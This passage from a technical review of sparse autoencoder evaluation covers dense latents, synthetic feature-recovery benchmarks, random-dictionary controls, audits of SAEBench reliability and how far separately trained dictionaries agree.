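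*Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* describes a penalty on elements that fire often, but the researchers were unsure whether it made the dictionaries better. If f₀ is 0.1, an element that fires on half of all inputs adds 0.5 + 2.5 = 3 to the penalty. Five elements that each fire on a separate fifth of those inputs add 0.2 each, or 1 in total. Splitting one unclear element into five unclear ones therefore cuts the penalty by two thirds without changing L0. A commenter on the paper raised a related objection, that dense elements might be the axes of a space the network uses on every token. Splitting them could then raise interpretability scores while making the dictionary less faithful to the network.

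#### Do they come from the network or from training?

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether training produces dense elements regardless of the data:

1. They trained an SAE on a late layer of Gemma 2 2B and found the elements that fired on more than 10% of tokens.
2. They removed from every activation the part lying in the space that those elements span.
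3. They trained a new SAE on what was left.
4. For comparison, they did the same with an equal number of elements that were not dense.

The new SAE had almost no dense elements, whereas the comparison SAE still had many. The result was the same for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 elements. Longer training did not reduce the number of dense elements either.

Most of the densest elements also came in opposite pairs. For each pair of elements, Sun and colleagues multiplied the encoder similarity by the decoder similarity, then scored each element by its highest product. A pair with similarities of −0.95 and −0.96, for example, has a product of 0.91. Most elements that fired on over 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. Near-duplicates would also score highly, but Sun and colleagues found none among these elements.

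Such pairs make sense for a quantity that every input has. Suppose a direction measures how far a token is from the middle of its sentence, negative before the middle and positive after it. An SAE's coefficients can't be negative, so it needs one element for each half of the scale, and each fires on about half of all tokens. Knowing which element fires only tells us which half of the sentence the token is in, while the size of its coefficient gives the distance from the middle.

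Sun and colleagues then looked for what the dense elements in Gemma 2 2B represent and found six kinds:

| Kind | What it follows | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation with that distance above 0.4 in size |
| Context-binding | The current topic, which differs from text to text | Adding the direction steers the model's continuation to that topic |
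| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on the next token | Removing some of them changes how confident the model's predictions are |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 most affected tokens share a letter |
| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, as opposed to words like "the" | This grouping predicts firing fairly well in early layers |
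| Principal component | The direction of greatest variance | One pair rebuilds most of it |

The strongest evidence comes from interventions. For one nullspace pair, removing the direction lowered the entropy of the model's predictions, making the model more confident. Freezing the scaling step that normalises activations made this effect considerably smaller, so the model seems to adjust its confidence through that step.

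Context-binding elements could explain why some dense elements get poor labels. In one text, a pair in layer 12 seemed to distinguish facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another, healthcare from a press conference. The researchers steered the model along such pairs and asked a language model which member of the pair each continuation resembled. The answer was "unclear" 2–5% of the time when the examples came from the same text and 53–80% of the time when they came from other texts. The direction may track whichever topic is current, in which case no fixed label would fit it. It may also represent an abstract property that nobody has recognised yet.

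The retraining experiment is good evidence that dense elements depend on something in the activations, but weaker evidence that each one is a feature. If many sparse concepts shared a small space, an SAE might represent them with a few dense mixtures, and removing the space would remove those mixtures too. Sun and colleagues accept that some dense elements may be noisy mixtures of this kind. They explained fewer than half of the dense elements they studied.

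Even when the network has a real dense signal, the elements may describe it along the wrong axes. Dense elements fire together so often that many sets of directions can rebuild the same space. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, an earlier workshop version of the work, reports that the space spanned by the dense elements stayed much the same when the SAE started from a different seed, but the individual elements changed. A researcher can therefore trust the space more than the label of any one dense element.

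## Whether good scores show that the right features were found

A good score on any of these checks is evidence that an SAE found the right features only if a wrong dictionary would score worse. Researchers have tested this by training SAEs on artificial activations with known features, running the checks on partly random dictionaries, and examining how reliable the standard benchmarks are.

### Recovering known features

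Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial activations from 3,200 features, each a random direction in 100 dimensions. Each activation contained 20 features on average, with strengths that varied moderately around 1. Every SAE had 3,200 elements and a target L0 of 20, matching the true number of features and the average number present. The data had 32 times as many features as dimensions, which is closer to the proportions of real SAEs than the ratio of about two used in most earlier tests of this kind.

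Recovery was measured by finding the dictionary element most similar to each true feature. A cosine similarity above 0.8 is good evidence of a match, because the closest of 3,200 random directions would typically have a similarity of only about 0.35.

When all features were equally common, the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 features (BatchTopK matched 3). The TopK SAE recovered 99.9%, so the activations contained enough information to identify the features.

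In a more realistic version, the most common feature appeared in about one input in 16 and the rarest in about one in 316,000. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but the TopK SAE recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%.

Nearly all the recovered features were common ones, which helps explain the high scores. The most common 8% of features account for over half of all firings, and therefore over half of the variance. An SAE can score well by representing a few hundred features accurately and the rest crudely. Half of the features each occur in fewer than one input in 2,200, so missing any one of them barely changes the error.

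Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK did better because its strict limit on the number of active features for each input allows fewer alternative solutions. They doubt that this advantage carries over to language models, because partly random TopK dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B scored nearly as well as trained ones.

The test may also be harder than the real task, because its features are crowded. Suppose an SAE measured only how far an activation extends along each true feature. With 20 features present in 100 dimensions, about 57 absent features would seem at least as strong as a typical present one. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, with 160 of 73,728 random directions present and the same spread of strengths, only about 13 would. The experiment is good evidence that an SAE can explain most of the variance without finding the features, but its recovery rates may not apply to language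 models.

#### Hierarchy, correlation and rare features

SynthSAEBench, by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, is larger and less crowded, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. A feature's closest neighbour typically has a similarity of 0.15, compared with about 0.36 in the 100-dimensional test. They estimate that a billion features would overlap about this much in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. The artificial data also imitate three properties of language:

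- **Hierarchy:** 10,880 of the features form 128 trees. A feature can fire only when its parent does, and only one child of a parent can fire at a time, as with "dog" and "bird" under "animal".
- **Correlation:** 25 shared random factors influence which features fire, so some features tend to occur together.
- **Long-tailed frequencies:** the probability that a feature fires falls from 40% for the most common to 0.05% for the rarest.

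The standard test uses SAEs with only 4,096 elements, fewer than the number of true features, on the assumption that real SAEs also have fewer elements than a language model has concepts. Two scores compare the elements with the true features. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is their average similarity when they are paired one to one to maximize total similarity. The F1 score measures how well each element's firing predicts the presence of its closest feature.

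One-to-one pairing matters when an element mixes features. Suppose one element lies halfway between two perpendicular features and another element resembles neither. If both features could be paired with the mixed element, each would have a similarity of 0.71. With one-to-one pairing, the second feature must be paired with the other element, so its similarity is 0 and the average falls to 0.35.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of SAE at L0 values from 15 to 45. Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1 scores but reconstructed activations poorly. Matching-pursuit SAEs had the lowest reconstruction error but poor MCC and F1 scores. Choosing an SAE by reconstruction error alone would therefore have excluded those that matched the features best. This result is separate from the earlier finding that a correct dictionary can have a higher error when L0 is too low.

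A further experiment suggests how matching pursuit got its low error. When the researchers packed the same features into fewer dimensions, the other SAEs explained less of the variance. The matching-pursuit SAEs explained more, but their MCC and F1 scores fell. Because of accidental overlaps between features, their search seems to select elements that fit the activation but do not correspond to the features present in it.

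No SAE recovered the features perfectly, and the best F1 score was about 0.88. Classifiers trained with the correct labels reached 0.974. SAEs never see labels, so they can't be expected to do as well, but the comparison shows that a simple linear measurement could extract the information from the activations.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that SAEs and their training are the bottleneck, not the hypothesis that networks store concepts as directions. That must be true for their synthetic data, where every activation is a sum of directions by design. But the hypothesis may not hold in language models, where SAEs could fail for both reasons. An SAE might do well on SynthSAEBench and still fail on a real network, though it is unlikely to work on harder data if it fails on the benchmark.

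Even the ranking of SAE types is not settled. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their own four SAEs on SynthSAEBench, TopK recovered the features best and Matryoshka worst. With 20 active elements, the average similarity between a true feature and its closest element was 0.64 for TopK and 0.31 for Matryoshka. Their measure and training settings differed from those of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who had also given their Matryoshka SAEs a specially adapted method for reviving dead elements. The choice of settings may therefore matter as much as the type of SAE.

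### Partly random dictionaries

For a real network, researchers can instead check whether a dictionary that is unlikely to contain the right features gets similar scores. Korznikov and colleagues trained three controls of this kind on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 elements each:

- **Frozen decoder:** the elements are random directions that never change, and only the encoder learns.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the elements start as random directions and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting direction.
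- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder's directions stay random, so chance largely decides which inputs each element responds to. The thresholds and the decoder still learn.

The best control came close to the fully trained SAE on labelling (0.87 against 0.90) and probing (0.69 against 0.72), and slightly exceeded it on editing (0.73 against 0.72). The labelling score is accuracy on the detection test, where guessing would score 0.5.

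The editing test, RAVEL, measures how well an edit changes one fact about something without changing others. For example, an edit might copy some of the coefficients for "Tokyo" into the explanation of "Paris". It succeeds if the language model's output then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The score averages success at changing the intended fact and success at preserving the others.

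These best scores come from different controls, as the full results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 show.

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing with one element | Probing with five elements | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

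No single control matches the trained SAE on everything. The frozen decoder does best on one-element probing but scores only 0.55 on editing. That is close to failure, because an edit that changed nothing would preserve all the other facts and so probably score about 0.5. The soft-frozen decoder edits as well as the trained SAE but is worse at probing.

#### How much the controls learn

The soft-frozen decoder is less random than its name implies, because training can tilt each element a long way towards a real feature. An element with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can also have a similarity of up to 0.6 to some perpendicular direction, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only 0.02.

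Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has practically no chance of lying within the range of any of the 73,728 elements. That rules out an exact match, but an element can help rebuild a feature or change the model's answer without one.

In their experiments, completely fixed elements, drawn evenly from all directions, gave an explained variance of 0.43 and an editing score of 0.56. In the soft-frozen control, where each element could move as long as its similarity to its starting direction stayed above 0.95, the figures rose to 0.69 and 0.68. Much of this control's good editing score therefore probably comes from what it learned.

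Both decoder controls also have a fully trained encoder. Labelling and probing use only the coefficients, which the encoder computes, so a control can score well on both tests regardless of its elements' directions.

David Chanin demonstrated this in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* by shuffling the decoder of a public Gemma Scope SAE, so that each coefficient multiplied the wrong element. He also tested an SAE with entirely random weights, adjusted to have the same L0.

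| Test | Original SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing with five elements | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Labelling | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Editing | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

Shuffling made no difference to probing or labelling. These tests can show that an SAE's encoder responds to recognisable things, but not that the directions in its dictionary are right. The editing test does depend on the directions, and its score collapsed after shuffling.

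The entirely random SAE did clearly worse than the original on all three tests, so training does improve these scores. But its probing score was 0.744, and someone who saw only that number could mistake the random SAE for a weak but useful one.

#### Are small gaps important?

The trained SAEs usually did better than the controls, although Korznikov and colleagues describe the controls as matching them. Over two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B, with three seeds each, the trained SAE had significantly higher explained variance in all 30 comparisons. It also did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three seeds, the lack of a significant difference in the remaining comparisons is weak evidence that the dictionaries are equally good.

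Some gaps were also larger than in the main results. For example, at layer 19 of Gemma, the JumpReLU SAE scored 0.81 on one-element probing, compared with 0.74 for its best control.

A small gap between random directions and a learned dictionary can be important if the cases that random directions miss are the hard ones. For example, random directions might be good enough to recognise that a text is in French, while only a learned dictionary could recognise a subtler concept. An average over easy tasks would hide the difference. But this is also a weakness of the tests, because when random directions already get most of the possible score, there is little room to distinguish a good dictionary from a mediocre one.

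Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs in general. They recommend training all three controls whenever someone proposes a new type of SAE, and comparing the gaps on each test separately. Adding Chanin's two controls would help show whether a high score comes from the encoder or from the dictionary.

### Dictionaries for untrained networks

One can randomise the network instead of the dictionary. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights.

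In many settings, reconstruction and labelling scores were similar for trained and random models. For the largest model, the two sets of labelling scores overlapped across the layers, although smaller models showed a clearer gap. The labels did have some meaning, since labelling scores fell to about chance in another control, where a trained model received random noise in place of each token, with new noise every time the token appeared.

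The likely reason is that even a random network preserves information about which words it has read. If an activation is a sparse sum of directions, multiplying it by a random matrix W gives another sparse sum with the same coefficients:

W(Σ cⱼdⱼ) = Σ cⱼ(Wdⱼ)

A word such as "Canada" therefore still has its own direction, and an SAE can learn an element that fires on the word and is correctly labelled "Canada". Real networks are not linear, but in small experiments Heap and colleagues found that random non-linear networks also preserved sparse structure and sometimes seemed to increase it. They did not determine which effect matters more in language models.

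So an SAE for a random network may describe that network correctly, but its good labels are not evidence that the network has learned anything.

Heap and colleagues looked for a difference between trained and random models by using entropy to measure how widely each element's activation was spread over different tokens. An element that fires on a single token has an entropy of 0. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, which fits the idea that these layers represent more abstract concepts. In random models, it tended to be lower and did not rise in the same way.

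High entropy alone does not prove abstraction. The noise control had consistently high entropy because its elements had no stable relationship with any token. The measure is therefore informative only alongside a good labelling score. Heap and colleagues treat the entropy measure as a proof of concept and do not claim that SAEs fail to capture what trained models have learned.

### Auditing the benchmarks

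No single test covers everything a researcher might want from a dictionary, so Karvonen and colleagues collected eight in SAEBench.

| Test | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the language model predicts text from the reconstruction |
| Labelling | How well an element's label predicts where it fires |
| Sparse probing | How well a few elements identify a known concept |
| Absorption | How often other elements take over part of a general concept |
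| Editing (RAVEL) | Whether an edit changes one fact and preserves others |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing elements removes knowledge of biology but not of other subjects |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether removing a few elements stops a classifier from using a misleading cue |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing a few elements harms one classifier but not related ones |

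SCR starts with a biased classifier. For example, if all the doctors in the training texts are men and all the nurses are women, the classifier partly learns gender instead of profession. The test removes the N elements most strongly associated with gender and measures how much of the accuracy gap to an unbiased classifier this closes. If the biased classifier scores 60%, the unbiased one 90% and the corrected one 72%, SCR is (72 − 60)/(90 − 60) = 0.4.

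TPP uses a separate classifier for each of several categories, such as professions. If removing ten elements lowers the accuracy of the "nurse" classifier by 20 percentage points and the accuracy of the others by an average of 5 points, TPP is 0.15.

Karvonen and colleagues ran SAEBench on seven types of SAE. Matryoshka SAEs did slightly worse than TopK and BatchTopK on the usual plot of error against L0, but at L0 values between 40 and 200 they did best on five of the eight tests (absorption, editing, probing, SCR and TPP). Most of these five test whether an SAE keeps concepts separate. The Matryoshka advantage grew with dictionary size but often disappeared at higher L0 values, and on SCR it did not appear in the much smaller Pythia-160M.

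The ranking of the other types also depended on the test. ReLU SAEs recovered the least loss, but some large ones with an L0 above 200 had the best scores of all on one-element probing. Karvonen and colleagues advise against combining the test scores into one number because any weights would be arbitrary and the scores differ in scale and noise.

#### Noise in repeated runs

Chanin audited six scores from SAEBench, including a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5. To measure noise, he ran each test five times on the same SAE, changing only the test's random seed.

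If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of s, the difference between two runs' scores has a standard deviation of s√2. When s is estimated from five runs, the scores of two SAEs must differ by more than 2.78 × s√2, or about 3.93s, for a researcher to be 95% confident that the difference is not noise.

| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
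| Editing | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Probing, 113 datasets, five elements | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Labelling | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Probing, 5 datasets, one element | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 elements removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 elements removed | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 elements removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

For TPP with 50 elements removed, the scores of two SAEs would have to differ by almost as much as the score itself before a single run of each could be trusted to show a difference. The 0.03 gap in one-element probing between Korznikov and colleagues' trained SAE and their frozen decoder would also be too small to trust from a single run of each.

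Repeating the test measures only part of the noise, because retraining an SAE also changes its scores. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed in one setting, with three seeds for each. Only seven of 34 scores clearly distinguished the versions. Four of these measured reconstruction, two came from the larger probing test and one came from editing. On several others, including SCR with ten elements removed, a different version scored best with each seed.

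The tests agreed only when the SAEs were very different. The average correlation between the rankings from different scores was 0.44 for BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs with different L0 values, but 0.08 for the four similar Matryoshka SAEs. Many papers on new SAEs report improvements over similar SAEs, which a single benchmark run may not be able to detect.

#### Scores that fall during training

If training improves a dictionary, a score that measures its quality should rise as training proceeds. Chanin trained four SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens and tested them at 28 points during training. TPP fell for all four when 50 or more elements were removed. At its standard setting of ten elements, SCR fell for both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens.

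A falling score doesn't prove that a test is faulty, because longer training could make an SAE worse in some respects. For instance, a concept might split across more elements, so that removing a fixed number of elements leaves more of the concept behind. Deciding between these explanations requires SAEs whose quality is known.

#### Comparison with known features

Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench and built artificial versions of probing, SCR and TPP. A probing task might be to detect whether feature 1,347 is present, or whether at least one of two features is. He calculated the rank correlation between each score and MCC. A correlation of 1 would mean that ranking the SAEs by that score gives the same order as ranking them by their similarity to the true features.

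Probing correlated fairly well with MCC, at 0.49 for single features and 0.87 for combinations, using 16 elements. However, nearly every SAE had above 99% accuracy on single features while their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, so the test could not distinguish good SAEs from much better ones.

TPP had a correlation of −0.03 at its standard setting of ten elements. Its correlation was 0.42 on features that the SAEs were not expected to learn because they were too rare. A good test should show no correlation on those features.

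SCR had a correlation of 0.65 when it removed ten elements but −0.64 when it removed 500, so better dictionaries tended to score worse at the higher setting. Even at the standard setting, a perfect dictionary, with the exact features and coefficients, scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. When Chanin changed how often the artificial features fired or how much their strength varied, the correlation at the standard setting ranged from −0.10 to 0.90, although he used only five trained SAEs for each variant.

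*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* therefore recommends dropping SCR and TPP. The case against them is strong because they failed in different ways on real and artificial activations. The failure of the perfect dictionary is especially hard to dismiss, although the artificial tasks only imitate the originals. Labelling and editing tests need real text or a real language model, so the audit could not check them against known features.

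The larger probing test was the most reliable, but it does not test the dictionary itself. Its score was 0.881 both before and after Chanin shuffled the decoder, which holds the dictionary's elements. SCR and TPP did detect the shuffling. If researchers drop those two, editing is the only remaining score of the six audited that depends on the elements' directions, so they still need reconstruction error or another test that uses the decoder.

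Dropping the two tests also removes some of the evidence for Matryoshka SAEs. They still do better on absorption, editing and probing, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's results with known features support this advantage. But Korznikov and colleagues found the opposite on the same artificial data, so the question is still open.

### A standard for a real task

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) made an early attempt to set a standard of known features for a real network in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*. They used labelled examples to build a dictionary for one narrow task, then judged SAEs against it.

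The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". Three facts matter: which name appears once, which appears twice, and which comes first. Makelov and colleagues built a supervised dictionary for these facts in GPT-2 small, then compared SAEs with it on three tests:

1. **Reconstruction:** they replaced activations with reconstructions to see whether the model could still do the task. They also removed the reconstruction and left only the error and the average, to see whether the model then failed.
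2. **Control:** they tried to change one fact, such as a name, by exchanging as few elements as possible.
3. **Interpretation:** they checked whether each element's firing matched a fact about the sentence.

The supervised dictionary did well on all three, so neither the task nor the idea of adding directions together could explain a poor result for an SAE. The SAEs had interpretable elements but controlled the model less well. SAEs trained only on sentences of this kind needed fewer changes than SAEs trained on general text, but neither matched the supervised dictionary.

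Makelov and colleagues also found two faults in the SAEs. When an activation represented two relevant facts with slightly different strengths, the SAEs tended to learn only the stronger one. They also tended to split a fact with two possible values, such as which name comes first, into many elements without clear meanings. Both faults also appeared in small artificial models, so they may not be specific to this task.

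A supervised dictionary reflects the facts that researchers chose to label, and an SAE might describe the same activations correctly using different concepts. The control test allows for this because the elements to exchange are chosen separately for each sentence, regardless of their meaning. The method is hard to extend to other tasks because researchers must already know which facts the network uses. Earlier work had traced how GPT-2 small finds the answer in this task, but few tasks have been studied in such detail.

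## Agreement between separately trained dictionaries

Researchers can build a supervised dictionary for very few tasks, so they also need a check that works without known features. One such check is to retrain an SAE with a different random seed and see whether it learns the same elements. If the activations have one correct dictionary and training finds it, a new seed should change only the order of the elements.

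Two dictionaries can score the same on every other check and still have no element in common. Suppose again that a network stores the time of day as a position on a circle, and that a dictionary has four elements pointing up, down, left and right. Rotating all four by 45° gives a second dictionary. Both dictionaries rebuild every position exactly and, if all times are equally common, have the same L0, dominance, coherence and firing frequencies. Yet the most similar pair of elements, one from each dictionary, has a cosine similarity of only 0.71.

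The random seed can affect how well a dictionary works in practice. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) tests how well 15 dictionaries can steer an astronomy model's estimates of redshift, which indicates how far away a galaxy is. With size and sparsity fixed, changing the seed changed the steering score by up to 18.4 percentage points. Reconstruction quality did not predict which dictionaries would steer well.

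### Matching the elements of two dictionaries

The simplest measure of agreement is the mean maximum cosine similarity (MMCS). For each element aᵢ of dictionary A, it takes the most similar element of dictionary B and averages the results:

MMCS = average over i of max over j of cos(aᵢ, bⱼ)

Suppose A contains (1, 0) and (0.96, 0.28), while B contains (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both elements of A are close to (1, 0) in B, with similarities of 1 and 0.96, so the MMCS is 0.98. No element of A is close to (0, 1), but this doesn't lower the score because several elements of A can share one match in B. Matching each element of B to its closest element in A instead gives similarities of 1 and 0.28, which average 0.64. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) averages the two scores, giving 0.81 here.

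One-to-one matching, which SynthSAEBench also uses, avoids this problem. In this example, the best pairing has similarities of 1 and 0.28, which average 0.64. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing, but its running time grows with the cube of the dictionary size. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) report in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* that it took a few hours for 65,536 elements.

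An average similarity of 0.7 could mean that every element has a fairly similar counterpart, or that 70% have an exact copy and the rest match nothing. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, therefore count shared elements. They match the dictionaries twice, by decoder directions and then by encoder directions. They count an element as shared if both matchings give it the same counterpart and both similarities are at least 0.7.

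Duplicates within a dictionary can inflate any of these scores. When Choi and colleagues used their similarity penalty to remove nearly all the duplicates from dictionaries for CLIP, the average matched similarity fell from 0.85 to 0.78.

Elements with the same direction can still fire on different inputs. Researchers test for this by correlating the coefficients of two matched elements across the same inputs. Choi and colleagues found that matched elements in matching-pursuit SAEs for CLIP had an average similarity of 0.69 but an average coefficient correlation of only 0.28.

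Correlation also has limitations. It ignores scale, so it is 1 even if one element's coefficients are always twice the other's. It can be high for different concepts that usually occur together, and it is unreliable for elements that fire only a few times in the sample. Papers also use the name "mean correlation coefficient" for different measures. Song and colleagues use it for the average cosine similarity between matched directions, while Choi and colleagues use it for the correlation of coefficients.

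### How well random dictionaries match

A similarity of 0.3 may seem to show partial agreement but can be pure chance. Two random directions in n dimensions typically have a similarity of about 1/√n, but each element is compared with m candidates and keeps the best. The typical best match t is the value that all m candidates have an even chance of falling below:

Φ(t√n)ᵐ ≈ ½

| Elements | Dimensions | Typical best match by chance |
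|---|---|---|
| 3,200 | 100 | 0.35 |
| 16,384 | 768 | 0.14 |
| 131,072 | 4,096 | 0.07 |

Two studies from ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, compare agreement with a baseline of this kind. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu derived a formula for the random MMCS that came within 0.03% of measured values in 128 to 1,024 dimensions. Liu then trained TopK SAEs on a small transformer for arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction loss stopped improving by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the data), when the SAEs agreed with each other no more than random dictionaries do. Agreement kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and levelled off at 0.73, 2.44 times the random value of about 0.30.

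In a late layer of Pythia-410M, agreement was 4.3 to 4.7 times the random value, whatever the size of the dictionary. With 1,024 dimensions, the random value is only about 0.1, so the similarity was probably around 0.5. The ratio therefore does not mean that those dictionaries agreed more closely.

High agreement can also be temporary. When Liu reset dead elements during training, MMCS jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10, then fell below the level reached without resetting.

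*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports a similar delay. With limited computing power, reconstruction could seem to have converged while the similarity between dictionaries was within 1.5% of the random baseline. Longer training brought the directions into agreement, but agreement in coefficients and in effects on the network lagged behind. The study also treats comparisons between pairs of seeds as dependent. Nine independent runs give 36 pairs, so 36 similar scores are weaker evidence than 36 independent scores would be.

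Random directions are a lenient baseline because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. If two unrelated dictionaries of 16,384 elements both lay within the same 64 dimensions of a 768-dimensional layer, their typical best match would be about 0.47 instead of 0.14. Beating the random baseline may therefore show only that two runs found the same region of the space.

#### Changing the amount of data

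*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) varied the amount of training data instead of the seed, comparing SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was close to the reference even with little data. For one ReLU SAE, the share of loss recovered was 0.993 with 5 million tokens and 0.995 with 500 million. But for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, the fraction of elements shared with the reference was only 2% at 5 million tokens, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million.

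At 5 million tokens, matching by encoder and matching by decoder gave the same counterpart for 67% of the BatchTopK elements, although very few pairs were similar enough to count as shared. Elements matched this weakly can have unrelated meanings. In a ReLU SAE, for example, an element for medical words was matched with one for mathematical expressions and code.

Some of this agreement may come from starting with the same initial weights. In two of the three examples that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the matched elements have the same position in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless both runs began with the same random weights. Paulo and Belrose point out a similar problem with Gemma Scope, whose SAEs all started from one seed. An earlier study matched elements between adjacent layers of that collection, and the shared seed probably contributed to its success.

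### How much repeated runs agree

In 2023, *[Research Update] Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal* compared each element of a dictionary with its closest match in a larger one and reported that the similarities peaked near 1 and near 0.3. The researchers speculated that the elements near 1 were the real features and the rest were dead elements or noise. Whether 0.3 is better than chance depends on the number of dimensions, since random dictionaries reach it in Liu's 128-dimensional model.

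Paulo and Belrose again found two groups of elements, those shared between runs and those not, when they changed only the random seed. They trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 elements on Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and two runs shared 42% of their elements. SAEs with 131,072 elements trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

In a comparison of nine runs for Pythia, about 35% of the elements in a typical run appeared in none of the other eight. If every element had the same 42% chance of reappearing in each other run, only 0.58⁸, or about 1%, would be missing from all eight. Elements must therefore differ greatly in how likely they are to recur.

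Some of the unshared elements were meaningful. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label had a detection score of 0.865. Its closest counterpart in another run had a similarity of 0.10 and fired on short groups of characters inside words. A single run can therefore miss concepts that another run finds.

Agreement fell when the dictionary was larger or more elements could fire, and rose with longer training. Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main cause of the disagreement, because absorption increases with sparsity and longer training, while disagreement decreases. They point instead to the many local minima of the training loss. They conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up activations, not a complete list of the features a model uses.

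#### The case for higher agreement

Song and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing that good training can produce high agreement and that researchers should report agreement alongside reconstruction and sparsity. They trained seven types of SAE with 16,384 elements on Pythia-160M, and the TopK SAEs reached an average matched similarity of about 0.80.

Similarity varied strongly with how often an element fired. Elements that fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens had an average similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for the few that fired most often. Matched elements with more similar directions also tended to have more similar meanings. When a language model rated the similarity of matched elements' labels from 1 to 10, pairs with directional similarity below about 0.11 scored 1.7 on average, and those above 0.58 scored 8.3.

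Their theoretical argument uses a uniqueness theorem. If two TopK SAEs reconstruct the data exactly, their encoders recover the right coefficients, and the data cover enough combinations of elements, the dictionaries must be the same apart from order and scale. For m elements with k active at once, the theorem guarantees this with

k × (number of ways to choose k elements from m)²

suitable examples. With m = 16 and k = 3, this is 3 × 560² = 940,800. Fewer may be enough in practice, but for a real dictionary the number is far larger than any dataset. Real SAEs also do not reconstruct activations exactly, so the theorem does not explain the agreement of 0.80.

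Song and colleagues rank TopK and BatchTopK SAEs as the most consistent, whereas Paulo and Belrose found more agreement with L1-penalised SAEs. Song and colleagues chose the settings that gave each type its highest agreement, and averaged over elements. Many rare elements with poor matches lowered the average for their L1-penalised SAEs. Paulo and Belrose counted the elements whose matches exceeded a threshold. Applying both measures to the same SAEs would show how much of the disagreement comes from the measures.

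### Stable and unstable elements

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often each element recurs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on a middle layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 elements and 64 active per token. Only the starting weights differed, with the same data in the same order. For each element of one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained an element with a similarity of at least 0.7.

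They call an element stable if it recurs in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it recurs in at most 5%. About 52% of the elements were stable and 10% were unstable. On average, an element had about a 75% chance of recurring in another run.

Unstable elements fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. The unstable elements tended to respond to spelling, such as "Tor" at the start of a word, while stable elements more often responded to phrases such as "so as to". The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the labels for unstable elements and 11% of those for stable ones. Using only the labels, GPT-5 distinguished the two kinds with 88% accuracy.

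#### Removing elements

To find out how much the two kinds contribute, Gerasimov and colleagues set coefficients to zero. Because unstable elements fire less often and less strongly, they removed four unstable elements for every stable one:

1. They chose N stable elements at random, set their coefficients to zero and measured explained variance.
2. They did the same with 4N unstable elements.
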